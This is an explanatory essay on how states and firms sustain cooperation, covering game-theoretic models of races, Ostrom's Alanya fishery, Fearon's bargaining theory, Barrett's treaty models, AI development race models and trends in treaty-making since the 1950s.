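# Coordination between states and firms: whether today's capacity is enough, and how long-run forecasts should treat it

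## What is coordination capacity?

Coordination capacity is the ability of a set of actors to reach and keep agreements that solve collective action problems of a given difficulty within a given time. The actors may be governments, companies, or people who fish the same bay. A collective action problem arises when each party does best by acting one way, but all of them would be better off if all acted another way. In an arms race, the usual example, two states spend heavily on weapons and neither ends up safer, but neither dares to stop first. Tariff wars and overfishing have much the same structure. Many people fear that the competition to build advanced AI does too, because a company that pauses to test its systems may lose ground to one that does not.

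Researchers study such problems using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), political science, and fieldwork in communities that share a pasture, forest or fishing ground.

### A race between two parties

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or race. Racing means giving up something they value, such as safety, to avoid falling behind. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

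| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Game theorists call this situation, in which nobody is malicious or confused, the prisoner's dilemma, after a tale of two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), only the order of the payoffs matters: cheating on a restrained partner beats mutual restraint, which beats mutual racing, which beats being the only one to hold back. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to hold.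 In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The pair did not cheat in every round, an early sign that people who meet again can do better than the payoff table predicts.

Larger groups often have a harder time coordinating. Suppose each member of a group has 10 units, and whatever they pay into a common pot is tripled and shared equally among all members. If everyone paid in all 10, everyone would triple their money. But a member who pays in 10 adds 30 to the pot and gets back only 6 of it in a group of five, and only 1 in a group of thirty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Brennan and Brooks argue that the temptation to cheat depends on how many others already contribute, not on the size of the group, because in realistic cases each further contribution adds less than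 the one before.

### Problems that need no policing

Drivers choosing a side of the road also need to coordinate, but their problem is different. The philosopher David Lewis analysed it in 1969 with a game that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reproduces. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) therefore describes such a solution as self-perpetuating. Drivers may find it hard to arrive at the same choice, but they don't need police to make them keep to it.

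Rousseau's stag hunt lies somewhere between the two. Two hunters get 2 each if both go after a stag, a hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither gains by deserting a partner who goes after the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other may still go after hares. Reassurance solves this problem, but it does not help A and B in the table, because if A becomes certain that B will hold back, A can get 5 by racing. Whether reassurance would work therefore depends on which game two rivals are in, and an observer cannot always tell that from the fact that they are racing.

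People use "coordination" for all of these, but coordination capacity concerns the harder kind, in which a party can gain by breaking the agreement.

### Capacity, difficulty and observed cooperation

Observed cooperation, such as treaties signed and promises kept, depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on coordination capacity. A problem's difficulty depends on the number of parties, the gain from cheating, how easily cheating can be detected and the time available. People who say that the world has become worse at cooperating are usually pointing to observed cooperation, such as fewer treaties and more broken promises.

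A small change to the table shows that the number of successful agreements can fall while capacity stays the same. Suppose A and B can impose a penalty, such as sanctions, that takes 1.5 points from whichever of them cheats, and let that figure represent their capacity. In an easy problem, cheating on a restrained partner yields 4 points. After the penalty it yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the agreement holds. In a hard problem, cheating yields 5, or 3.5 after the penalty, so the agreement fails. Now suppose that eight of the ten problems they face in one decade are easy, but only three of the ten in the next. Successful agreements fall from eight to three, even though the penalty is still 1.5 points.

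The error can also run the other way. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenged scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and a state that expects to break a demanding one will rarely spend years negotiating it. Downs and colleagues argued that one needs to know the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They admitted that their ways of estimating depth were crude, since nobody can observe that alternative.

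Researchers who study environmental agreements make a similar distinction. The chapter *Effectiveness* divides explanations of why some international regimes work better than others into those based on the nature of the problem and those based on the regime's ability to solve problems. The political scientist Arild Underdal led a research project in 1999–2000 that started from the proposition that some problems are intellectually simpler, or politically more "benign", and so easier to solve (CAS, *Explaining Regime Effectiveness*). This work has not produced a common scale of difficulty for comparing, for example, a fishing agreement with an arms treaty. Any claim that capacity has risen or fallen therefore depends on a judgement about whether the problems compared were equally hard.

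### A ruler, a fence or a contract

One old answer to how parties can get out of a race is a ruler with a monopoly of force, Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, who punishes anyone who cheats. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay made the "tragedy of the commons" famous, thought that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force of this kind. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, works through the arithmetic. Two herders who share a meadow earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze, while one who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with a loss of 1. A fine of 2 on overgrazing removes the incentive to cheat, because a herder who overgrazes alone then earns 9, less than the 10 from limiting the herd.

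The cure assumes that the ruler sees everything. If the ruler's agency punishes the right herder only 70 per cent of the time, and fines the honest one the other 30 per cent, restraint earns 9.4 and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders go back to overgrazing and also pay fines, so they end up worse off than with no agency. In this example the agency must be right more than three times in four to do any good. Ostrom had in mind real cases in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalised forests in which villagers had long limited their own use. The governments hired too few foresters and paid them so badly that taking bribes became common, and forests that had been restricted became open to all.

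Parties can also escape a race if circumstances make agreement unnecessary. If a fence divides the meadow, each herder's results depend on the weather and no longer on what the neighbour does. But Ostrom points out that somebody must maintain the fence, and that if the rain falls on one half this year and on the other half next year, both herders may do worse than they would by sharing. Some resources, such as migrating fish, also seem hard to divide this way.

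The remaining option is agreement among equals. In Ostrom's version, the two herders negotiate their own contract, adopt it only if both agree, and split the cost of an enforcer they choose. They know the meadow better than a distant official does, and each has a reason to watch the other. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi lists three global counterparts: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a defensive advantage so strong that each community can ignore its competitors.

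### The fishers of Alanya

Ostrom's best-known example of agreement without a ruler comes from Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast of Turkey, where the ecologist Fikret Berkes had studied the inshore fishery. About a hundred people fished there, mostly in boats with a crew of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with rules, and after more than a decade they had a system that worked.

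Each September the fishers in Alanya list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for starting sites. Every boat then moves one site east each day from September to January, while the fish migrate west, and one site west each day from January to May, while the fish return. This gives everyone a turn at the best sites. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from researchers at Arizona State University, reports that there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. Some fishers therefore drew no starting site and mended nets or fished with longlines until the rotation gave them one.

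Enforcement takes almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it is at a rich site will be there at dawn and will find any intruder. The others back the rightful holder because they will want the same support when their own turn comes. Ostrom reports few violations, which the fishers settled at the coffee house.

Fishers who agree to allocate sites by lottery may still need to police the agreement if some sites are much better than others. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, shows why with a game for two fishers and two sites. Suppose the good site yields 14 and the poor one 6, and two boats at the same site split the catch. Without rules, both go to the good site and get 7 each, leaving the other site empty. If they take turns, they average 10, but the fisher assigned to the poor site could get 7 instead of 6 by intruding on the other, so somebody has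 to stop him. If the good site yields only 8, the intruder would get 4 instead of 6 and has no reason to move. So depending on how unequal the sites are, fishers may race for the best one or only need to sort out who goes where. Kaivanto notes that in the fisheries that use such lotteries, the best sites yield more than twice as much as the worst, so they need policing. Rotation helps with that too, because a boat that stays on a good site out of turn takes it from a different fisher each day.

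It is somewhat doubtful that Alanya really managed without a ruler. Ostrom mentions that the fishers deposited their list with the mayor and the gendarmerie, and that national law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements". Çelik and Sağbaş interviewed nine of the town's fishers for *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi* (2020). They report that prominent local men had taken the richest grounds for themselves in the 1960s and refused to join the cooperative when the other fishers founded it in 1969. The founders went to the district gendarmerie, which used the force of law to bring these men under the rules. It is fair to say that the fishers ran the system without a ruler, but they relied on the gendarmerie to start it, and states in a similar position have no equivalent to turn to.

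Accounts of how the lottery ended also differ. Kaivanto writes that tourism had completely displaced fishing by 2005. Çelik and Sağbaş, who talked to the people involved, report about fifty active fishers and say that the lottery lapsed from the early 2000s because interest in fishing had declined and the remaining fishers no longer needed it. If they are right, the problem had become easier, and a visitor who saw no lottery and concluded that Alanya had lost its ability to cooperate would be making the school board member's mistake in reverse.

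The case has limits as a model for governments or large firms. The fishers knew one another, could see every violation, and had ten years to get the rules right. Ostrom stressed that many groups remain unable to coordinate because their members cannot talk to or trust one another, powerful members profit from the way things are, or conditions change too fast for the group to adapt.

### Treaties, norms and institutions

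Agreements among equals can take the form of treaties, norms or institutions. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, which others back with disapproval or punishment. An institution is a lasting set of rules about who may do what, and any body that runs them. These forms overlap in practice. Alanya's lottery was an institution, and what outlived it among the fifty remaining fishers looks more like a norm. Lewis thought that even plain conventions tend to turn into norms, because people come to rely on one another's conformity and reproach those who don't conform.

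None of this settles how much capacity states and firms have now, or how much they will need. Assadi holds that humanity would have to become "far better coordinated than it is now" to choose its own future. He also warns against inferring that future from the past, since for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government. Is today's coordination capacity enough for the problems states and firms already face? And can forecasters looking decades or centuries ahead assume that it will stay the same?

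## When do rivals keep an agreement that nobody can enforce?

Alanya's fishers could call on the gendarmerie, but states have no enforcer to call on, and neither do firms whose agreements the courts will not uphold. Their agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement without being compelled to. In the table for A and B, both parties prefer to cheat, but the table describes a single meeting, and rivals usually meet repeatedly.

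### Meeting again

Suppose A and B play the same game every year. Each promises to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 points a year. If A cheats, it gets 5 in the first year, but B then races too, and A gets 1 in every later year. So by cheating, A gains 2 points in the first year and loses 2 in every later year.

Whether that is a good deal depends on how much A cares about later years. Let w be the weight that A gives to a point next year compared with a point now, so that a point in two years counts for w², and so on. Holding back forever is then worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when

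w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what A gains by cheating, and the bottom is how much better off A is cheating unpunished than in an open race. The weight reflects both A's patience and the chance that there will be a next year. A government about to lose office may have a low weight even if its members are patient.

So far we have assumed that B notices the cheating after one year. If B takes k years, A gets 5 in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a lag of four years, w must be at least about 0.84. Slow detection makes agreements harder to keep because the cheater gains for longer and cares less about a punishment that comes later.

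Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If A and B each expect the other to race, racing is still the best response for both.

All this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not deter them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Similarly, if a secret lead leaves B permanently unable to retaliate, A gets 5 forever, which is better than getting 3 from the agreement, whatever weight A puts on the future. If the lead has only a probability q of becoming decisive before B notices, A keeps the agreement only if w(1 − q) ≥ 0.5 (with a lag of one year). If q is above one half, A will break the agreement however patient it is.

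Detection can deter cheating even when it is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example in which two countries agree to pause AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught cheating while the other can still respond ends up in the open race, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. The shorter the period for responding, the more monitoring both must pay for, and growth in compute shortens that period. If monitoring costs either country more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement over an open race, it will refuse to sign. If the two are equally advanced and getting ahead is by itself decisive, Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for any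 real treaty.

### Why rational rivals miss a good bargain

Rivals may also fail to reach an agreement at all. Fearon's main subject is war, which he treats as a failed bargain. If two states dispute $100, they can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Since war always destroys something, there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to it. Fearon therefore thinks that anyone explaining a war has to show why the states didn't take such a deal, not just that nobody stopped them from fighting.

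One reason rivals fail to agree is that each has private information and an incentive to misstate it. If both states are sure of winning, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but neither has reason to believe the other.

Suppose A knows that war would cost B either $20 or $40, but not which. The least B would accept is $30 in the first case and $10 in the second. If A offers $30, it gets peace and keeps $70. If it offers $10, it keeps $90 when B's costs are high, and otherwise gets a war worth $30 to A. The low offer is the better gamble if A thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B's costs are high. A may therefore knowingly accept an almost one-in-three risk of war. B cannot remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so either way. Powell (2006) describes this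 as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the state that makes it.

Fearon finds the same problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary likewise discounted Russian warnings in advance, predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can also make war more likely.

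Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Neither side can bind its future self, so neither believes the other's promise, even when the promise is good for both. This can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $45, so a split of the $100 is stable only if each side gets at least that much. If the first attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, an attack is worth $60 to either side, and no split is stable. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often this large, and thinks that shifts in power are a more common cause of war.

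A shift in power can cause a war. Suppose A and B divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. B has an even chance of winning today, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on, because A is growing. If B attacks now, it can expect $480, which is half of $1,000, minus the $20 cost of fighting. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only $250 to B, so A will have no reason to leave it more than that over the remaining nine years. Even if A hands over the whole $100 this year, B ends up with $350. So B attacks, although an even split every year would have given each of them $500.

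A would gladly promise the even split, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is stronger. Fearon stresses that this can happen even if B fears only the peace it will have to accept later, and not an attack. One solution is for A to limit its own growth, if B can rely on that limit.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect both problems in a race for advanced AI. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so they may disagree about who is ahead. And if AI speeds up AI research, power could shift very fast.

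### Broad treaties and deep ones

If B punishes A by racing forever, B also hurts itself, because it gets 1 a year instead of 3. Once A has cheated, both would gain by returning to the agreement. If A expects this, the threat of punishment does little to deter it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Scott Barrett (1998) therefore adds the requirement that the other parties must still want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Two parties can meet this requirement if the cheater makes amends by holding back for a year while the other races. B gets 5 that year, instead of the 3 it would get by starting again at once, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. A now gains 2 by cheating but loses 3 the year after, so it will keep the agreement if w is at least two thirds.

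An agreement that nobody can enforce is much harder to keep with many countries. Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If two countries both cut, each gets 2. If one cheats, it can make amends by cutting while the other does not. The other then gets 3, so it is willing to punish the cheater this way. If five countries all cut, each gets 11, and a country that quits while the others keep cutting gets 12. To punish it, the other four would have to stop cutting and accept 3 each while it makes amends, so they would rather forgive it and go back to 11. The same problem arises with only three countries, because each gets 5 when all of them cut.

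Now suppose that a cut costs 149 and is worth 1 to every country. An agreement among 150 countries can hold, but each gains only 1. With the earlier numbers, 150 countries could have gained 446 each, but only two would sign. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when there is little to gain from cooperating. It hardly helps if countries always keep the treaties they sign, because nothing obliges them to sign.

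Negotiators can respond by asking less of everyone. Barrett (2002) finds in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one. For example, countries reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan by removing every meaningful limit on dumping (Downs and colleagues, cited in Bernauer and colleagues).

Trade measures can improve on this choice. In the example with five countries, a country gains only 1 by quitting, so it will stay if it would lose more than 1 from the others' trade restrictions. The threat is credible as long as the restrictions do the members little harm, unlike punishing the quitter by polluting more, which would harm them a great deal. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free-riding on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Side payments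 are useful when countries differ, because those with the most to gain can pay others to join.

Barrett's model assumes that all countries are identical, which may exaggerate the trade-off between breadth and depth. Gilligan (2004) notes that the question of breadth against depth did not come up when many multilateral agreements were created. Bernauer and colleagues tested for the trade-off in a large set of treaties and found that monitoring and enforcement provisions do not appear to deter countries from joining. Provisions for assistance raised participation substantially, which fits Barrett's view of side payments.

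### Racing for a single prize

A and B can only race or hold back, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), rival teams choose how much safety to give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success, worth 1 to it, and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0, if it doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

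With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any team's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows every team's** | 42% | 67% |

The first row shows most clearly why the number of teams matters. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes somewhat more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With five teams, any one team probably won't win, so it has less reason to worry about causing a disaster.

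Knowledge makes things worse because some races are close, and when everyone knows where everyone stands, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. With two teams, lowering enmity to 0.5 cuts the 33 per cent risk to 19 per cent and the 42 per cent risk to 23 per cent. Although more teams usually mean more risk, there are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, so that skill matters much more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the winner is then very likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take few risks.

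The harm in this model comes from knowing how close the race is, and the teams have no agreement to check. Agreements depend on detecting something else, which is whether rivals are keeping them. But an inspector who looks for cheating could easily also reveal how close the race is.

Later models partly support these results. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) returned to the question of information. As Gan describes it, their model calculates how much safety countries choose depending on how much they know about one another's capabilities, and how the risk varies with this uncertainty and with how decisive the race is.

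Experiments also provide some evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a type of game in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, at a growing risk of a setback. Whoever leads after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in this type of game, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that people also responded to what their opponent had just done. So it may matter who knows that the race is close, because the team that is behind may take more risks.

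The biggest qualification is that restraint depends on how dangerous racing is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a racing firm. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the disaster occurs in a given period if it has not already happened. If the hazard rate is low, lasting restraint is impossible. In a middle range, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race no matter what, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

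When the hazard is in the middle range, restraint survives only if the firms discover each other's progress quickly enough, but when the hazard is high, restraint can survive any delay in detection. With a constant hazard and the growth, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's illustrations, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the firms tolerate a delay about seven times as long, and at 1 or above the delay no longer matters. In terms of the first table, a shared disaster lowers the payoff from racing enough that A no longer wants to cheat.

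*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is encouraging only if the parties recognise the danger and bear enough of it themselves. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard exactly and count only their own lost profits. They may therefore keep racing when the hazard is far too high for everyone else.

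Trust also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists model firms that each suspect their rival is a type that never stops racing. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### What a mechanism can change

Treaties, inspections, funds and other mechanisms can make restraint easier by changing one or more of the following:

- Payoffs: if a penalty cuts the yearly payoff from cheating from 5 to 4, the weight that A needs falls from 0.5 to one third.
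- The number of parties: a few countries can start without the rest, and rival teams can merge, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend.
- Detection time: if B notices cheating after six months instead of a year, A needs a yearly weight of only 0.25.
- The ability to commit: a party can leave a deposit with an outsider and lose it if it cheats, so that others need not rely on its word.
- The length of the relationship: if every year has a one-in-five chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient party has a weight of only 0.8, which is enough when detection takes three years but not when it takes four.

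## Has coordination between states improved or stagnated?

Whether coordination between states has improved depends on the period and the field. Over thousands of years, people have come to live in ever larger political units, which can stop their members from racing one another. Since about 2000, however, states have made far fewer new treaties, and several older agreements have lost members, funding or force.

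### From bands to states

In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages and bands. Today there are about 200 states. Carneiro extrapolated the decline and projected a single world state around 2300.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera used another method in 1997. He traced the territory of large states and empires over about five thousand years and calculated an "effective number" of states, which gives larger states more weight. Four equal states count as four, but if one holds 70 per cent of the land and the others 10 per cent each, they count as about two. His trend reaches a single state only around the year 3800.

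The two dates are 1,500 years apart because a trend of this kind barely constrains the forecast. If the number of units had fallen from 600,000 to 200 at a constant percentage rate, it would have halved about every 260 years and, at that rate, would reach one around the year 4000. Carneiro's date therefore requires the decline to speed up. The starting figure is also uncertain, since nobody counted villages in 1000 BC. Starting from 60,000 units, the same calculation gives a date around 4800.

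In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt based his forecast on a theoretical argument rather than an extrapolated trend. He argued that people and states will keep fighting until others recognise them as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons make this fighting too damaging to continue. He concluded that only a world state could end it permanently, and guessed that one would take one or two centuries to form.

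No state has ever covered the world, and large ones tend to break up. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land at its height and then dissolved, and the Soviet Union split into fifteen states in 1991. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and has 193 now, so the number of states has gone up in the period with the best records.

Even if the long trend continues, it is weak evidence about coordination among equals. Carneiro thought that political units gave up their independence only under force or the threat of it. Assadi gives a similar account of the spread of farming: farmers tended to take land from hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people on it. On these accounts, people came to live in larger units because some groups outcompeted others, not because the groups agreed to stop competing.

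### Counting treaties

Treaties are the most obvious record of agreement among equals. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. They found 34 to 37 in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013.

Other treaty counts fell over the same period. The UN's wider database lists 12,566 bilateral treaties concluded in the 1990s and 9,484 in the 2000s. According to the law professor Cindy Buys, the United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the next decade.

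The number of multilateral treaties fell from about 3.5 a year to 2, a much smaller drop than Kravik (2021) suggests in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*. Kravik writes that the number has been below two a year since 2000 and had never been below 34 "in any year" in the preceding five decades, but 34 was the lowest figure for a whole decade.

The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) allows the count to continue to 30 April 2026. The table groups treaties by date and counts only numbered entries, which leaves out most protocols and amendments. The last column also leaves out agreements on commodities such as coffee, cocoa and tin, which governments used to renegotiate every few years.

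| Date of treaty | Numbered entries | Without commodity agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 49 | 37 |
| 1980–1989 | 38 | 22 |
| 1990–1999 | 42 | 36 |
| 2000–2009 | 26 | 22 |
| 2010–2019 | 14 | 11 |
| 2020–April 2026 | 5 | 5 |

Pauwelyn and colleagues must have counted by a different rule, because their figures are lower. The UN list has four entries from 2012 and 2013, years for which they found none. One of the four is the Arms Trade Treaty, which they mention elsewhere in the same article. By either rule, the number fell sharply after the 1990s and has kept falling.

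Whether treaty-making held steady before 2000 is less certain. If commodity agreements are excluded, states made as many treaties in the 2000s as in the 1980s, and the 1990s look like a burst of activity after the Cold War. Only the years since 2010 are clearly below every earlier decade in the table.

Counting treaties also does not measure how much each one matters. The table includes the 2015 agreement on olive oil and table olives but not the Paris Agreement on climate change, because the UN files the latter under the 1992 climate convention. Treaties that governments deposit elsewhere are missing too, such as those on shipwrecks (2007), port checks on fishing vessels (2009) and fishing in the central Arctic Ocean (2018). The table covers only a small part of what states sign, since the United Nations had registered more than 73,000 treaties of all kinds by 2020. The General Assembly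 had also noted a considerable increase in the number that governments submitted. Governments fail to register many treaties, so that increase may partly reflect their registering a larger share.

### Why states sign fewer treaties

One explanation is saturation. Pauwelyn and colleagues point out that multilateral treaties now exist on most major policy issues, and many have nearly every state as a member. For example, 170 states belong to the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings, according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). States have also moved much of their work inside existing treaties. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have taken hundreds of decisions at their regular meetings, none of which counts as a new treaty.

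Saturation probably explains some of the decline in new treaties, but not all of it. If states were simply adjusting old treaties instead of writing new ones, the number of protocols and amendments should not have fallen. Figures from Pauwelyn and colleagues show that it fell by about a fifth, from 72 in the 1990s to 57 in the 2000s, while the number of new treaties fell by almost half.

Saturation would also mean that states had stopped trying, and Kravik finds that they haven't. In 2011, states asked the Red Cross to propose ways of filling gaps in the law on detention in civil wars. Russia, the United States, India and several others refused to consider binding rules. States then sought a non-binding result, but gave up on that too in 2018. Talks on weapons that select their own targets went much the same way. Many countries wanted a ban or a binding moratorium, but a small group, including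 the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel, rejected a ban.

Kravik concludes that the main obstacle is deadlock among the great powers, which he traces to the declining influence of the United States and its allies. Other states can negotiate treaties without the great powers, but these tend to leave out the countries whose behaviour matters most. Countries holding around 90 per cent of the world's stockpile of cluster munitions stayed out of the talks on the 2008 ban. When 122 states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017, no nuclear-armed state took part.

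Kravik's best evidence is an exception, the law of the sea, where states have kept making treaties. He gives three reasons:

- Nearly all states accept the basic rules.
- Rights and duties are spread fairly evenly, so that weaker states can bargain as a group.
- Negotiators have avoided forums that decide only by consensus, where any one state can block the rest.

In 2021 he expected states to soon conclude an agreement on marine life in the high seas. They adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations. This is only one case, but it suggests that both the choice of forum and rivalry among great powers matter.

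The third explanation is that states have turned to informal lawmaking, which means cooperating across borders through networks, standards and non-binding texts instead of treaties. Central banks, regulators and city governments often deal directly with their foreign counterparts, and many have no power to sign treaties. Pauwelyn and colleagues list eleven such arrangements, including the G20, the Financial Stability Board, the Kimberley scheme on conflict diamonds and the body that sets technical standards for the internet. The International Organization for Standardization had fewer than 10,000 standards in 2000 and more than 19,000 by 2012.

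Some governments favour informal agreements as a matter of policy. Germany tells its ministries to check, before they negotiate a treaty, whether a non-binding understanding would do. Informal rules are easier to revise, which is useful in fields that change quickly. Pauwelyn and colleagues add that people expect very high compliance with informal rules on finance, medical devices and the internet, higher than with many treaties. High compliance would not by itself show that these rules change behaviour.

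Growth in technical standards is weak evidence that coordination has only changed its form, because many of these standards solve the same kind of problem as driving on the right. A manufacturer that departs from a common plug or file format mostly hurts itself, so nobody has to police the standard. If the number of such standards doubled, we would learn little about the ability to stop a race. Bank capital rules are a better test of that ability, because a country can attract business by being laxer than its neighbours.

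The reasons for informality also vary between fields. Financial regulators mostly chose it from the start. In the Red Cross talks, states considered a non-binding text only after refusing a treaty, and they couldn't agree on the text either. So informal lawmaking seems to have replaced treaties where interests were already close, and much less where rivals feared one another.

### A denser web of environmental agreements

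Environmental treaties seem to support a more optimistic view. Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues (2021), in *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?*, studied 546 agreements that 200 countries signed between 1948 and 2015. They built a network that linked two countries only if they had signed more treaties together than chance would explain.

To estimate how many treaties two countries would share by chance, they reshuffled the treaties at random while keeping the number each country had signed. For example, two countries that each signed 50 out of 100 treaties would share about 25 by chance. The two countries are linked only if they share significantly more.

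No pair passed this test before 1971. The network grew quickly from then on, became stable around 1980 and grew fastest in the 1990s. The average number of signatories per treaty rose from 4 in 1948 to 31 in 2015. The average country had 30 treaties in 1992 and 76 in 2008.

These findings are compatible with a slowdown in treaty-making, because the network measures accumulated agreements, not how fast states add new ones. Countries seldom leave environmental treaties, so the network can keep getting denser even if states add very few new ones. The growth in links levelled off around 2000, when nearly every country had joined, although the average strength of the links kept rising.

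Pauwelyn and colleagues cite another count with a similar pattern, in which the number of environmental agreements in force grew by 146 per cent in the 1990s but by only 36 per cent between 2002 and 2012. The second percentage applies to a much larger base, so the gap in the number of agreements added is smaller. If there were 100 agreements in 1990, 146 were added in the 1990s and about 90 in the later decade.

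The study has two other limits. Carattini and colleagues had to drop 1,411 of the 1,998 treaties in their database because important dates were missing, though they believe they kept the largest and most important ones. The links also don't measure how much the treaties require of their members. The network is strongest on waste and hazardous substances and weaker on air and climate, where cutting emissions can be costly and every country benefits from the cuts others make.

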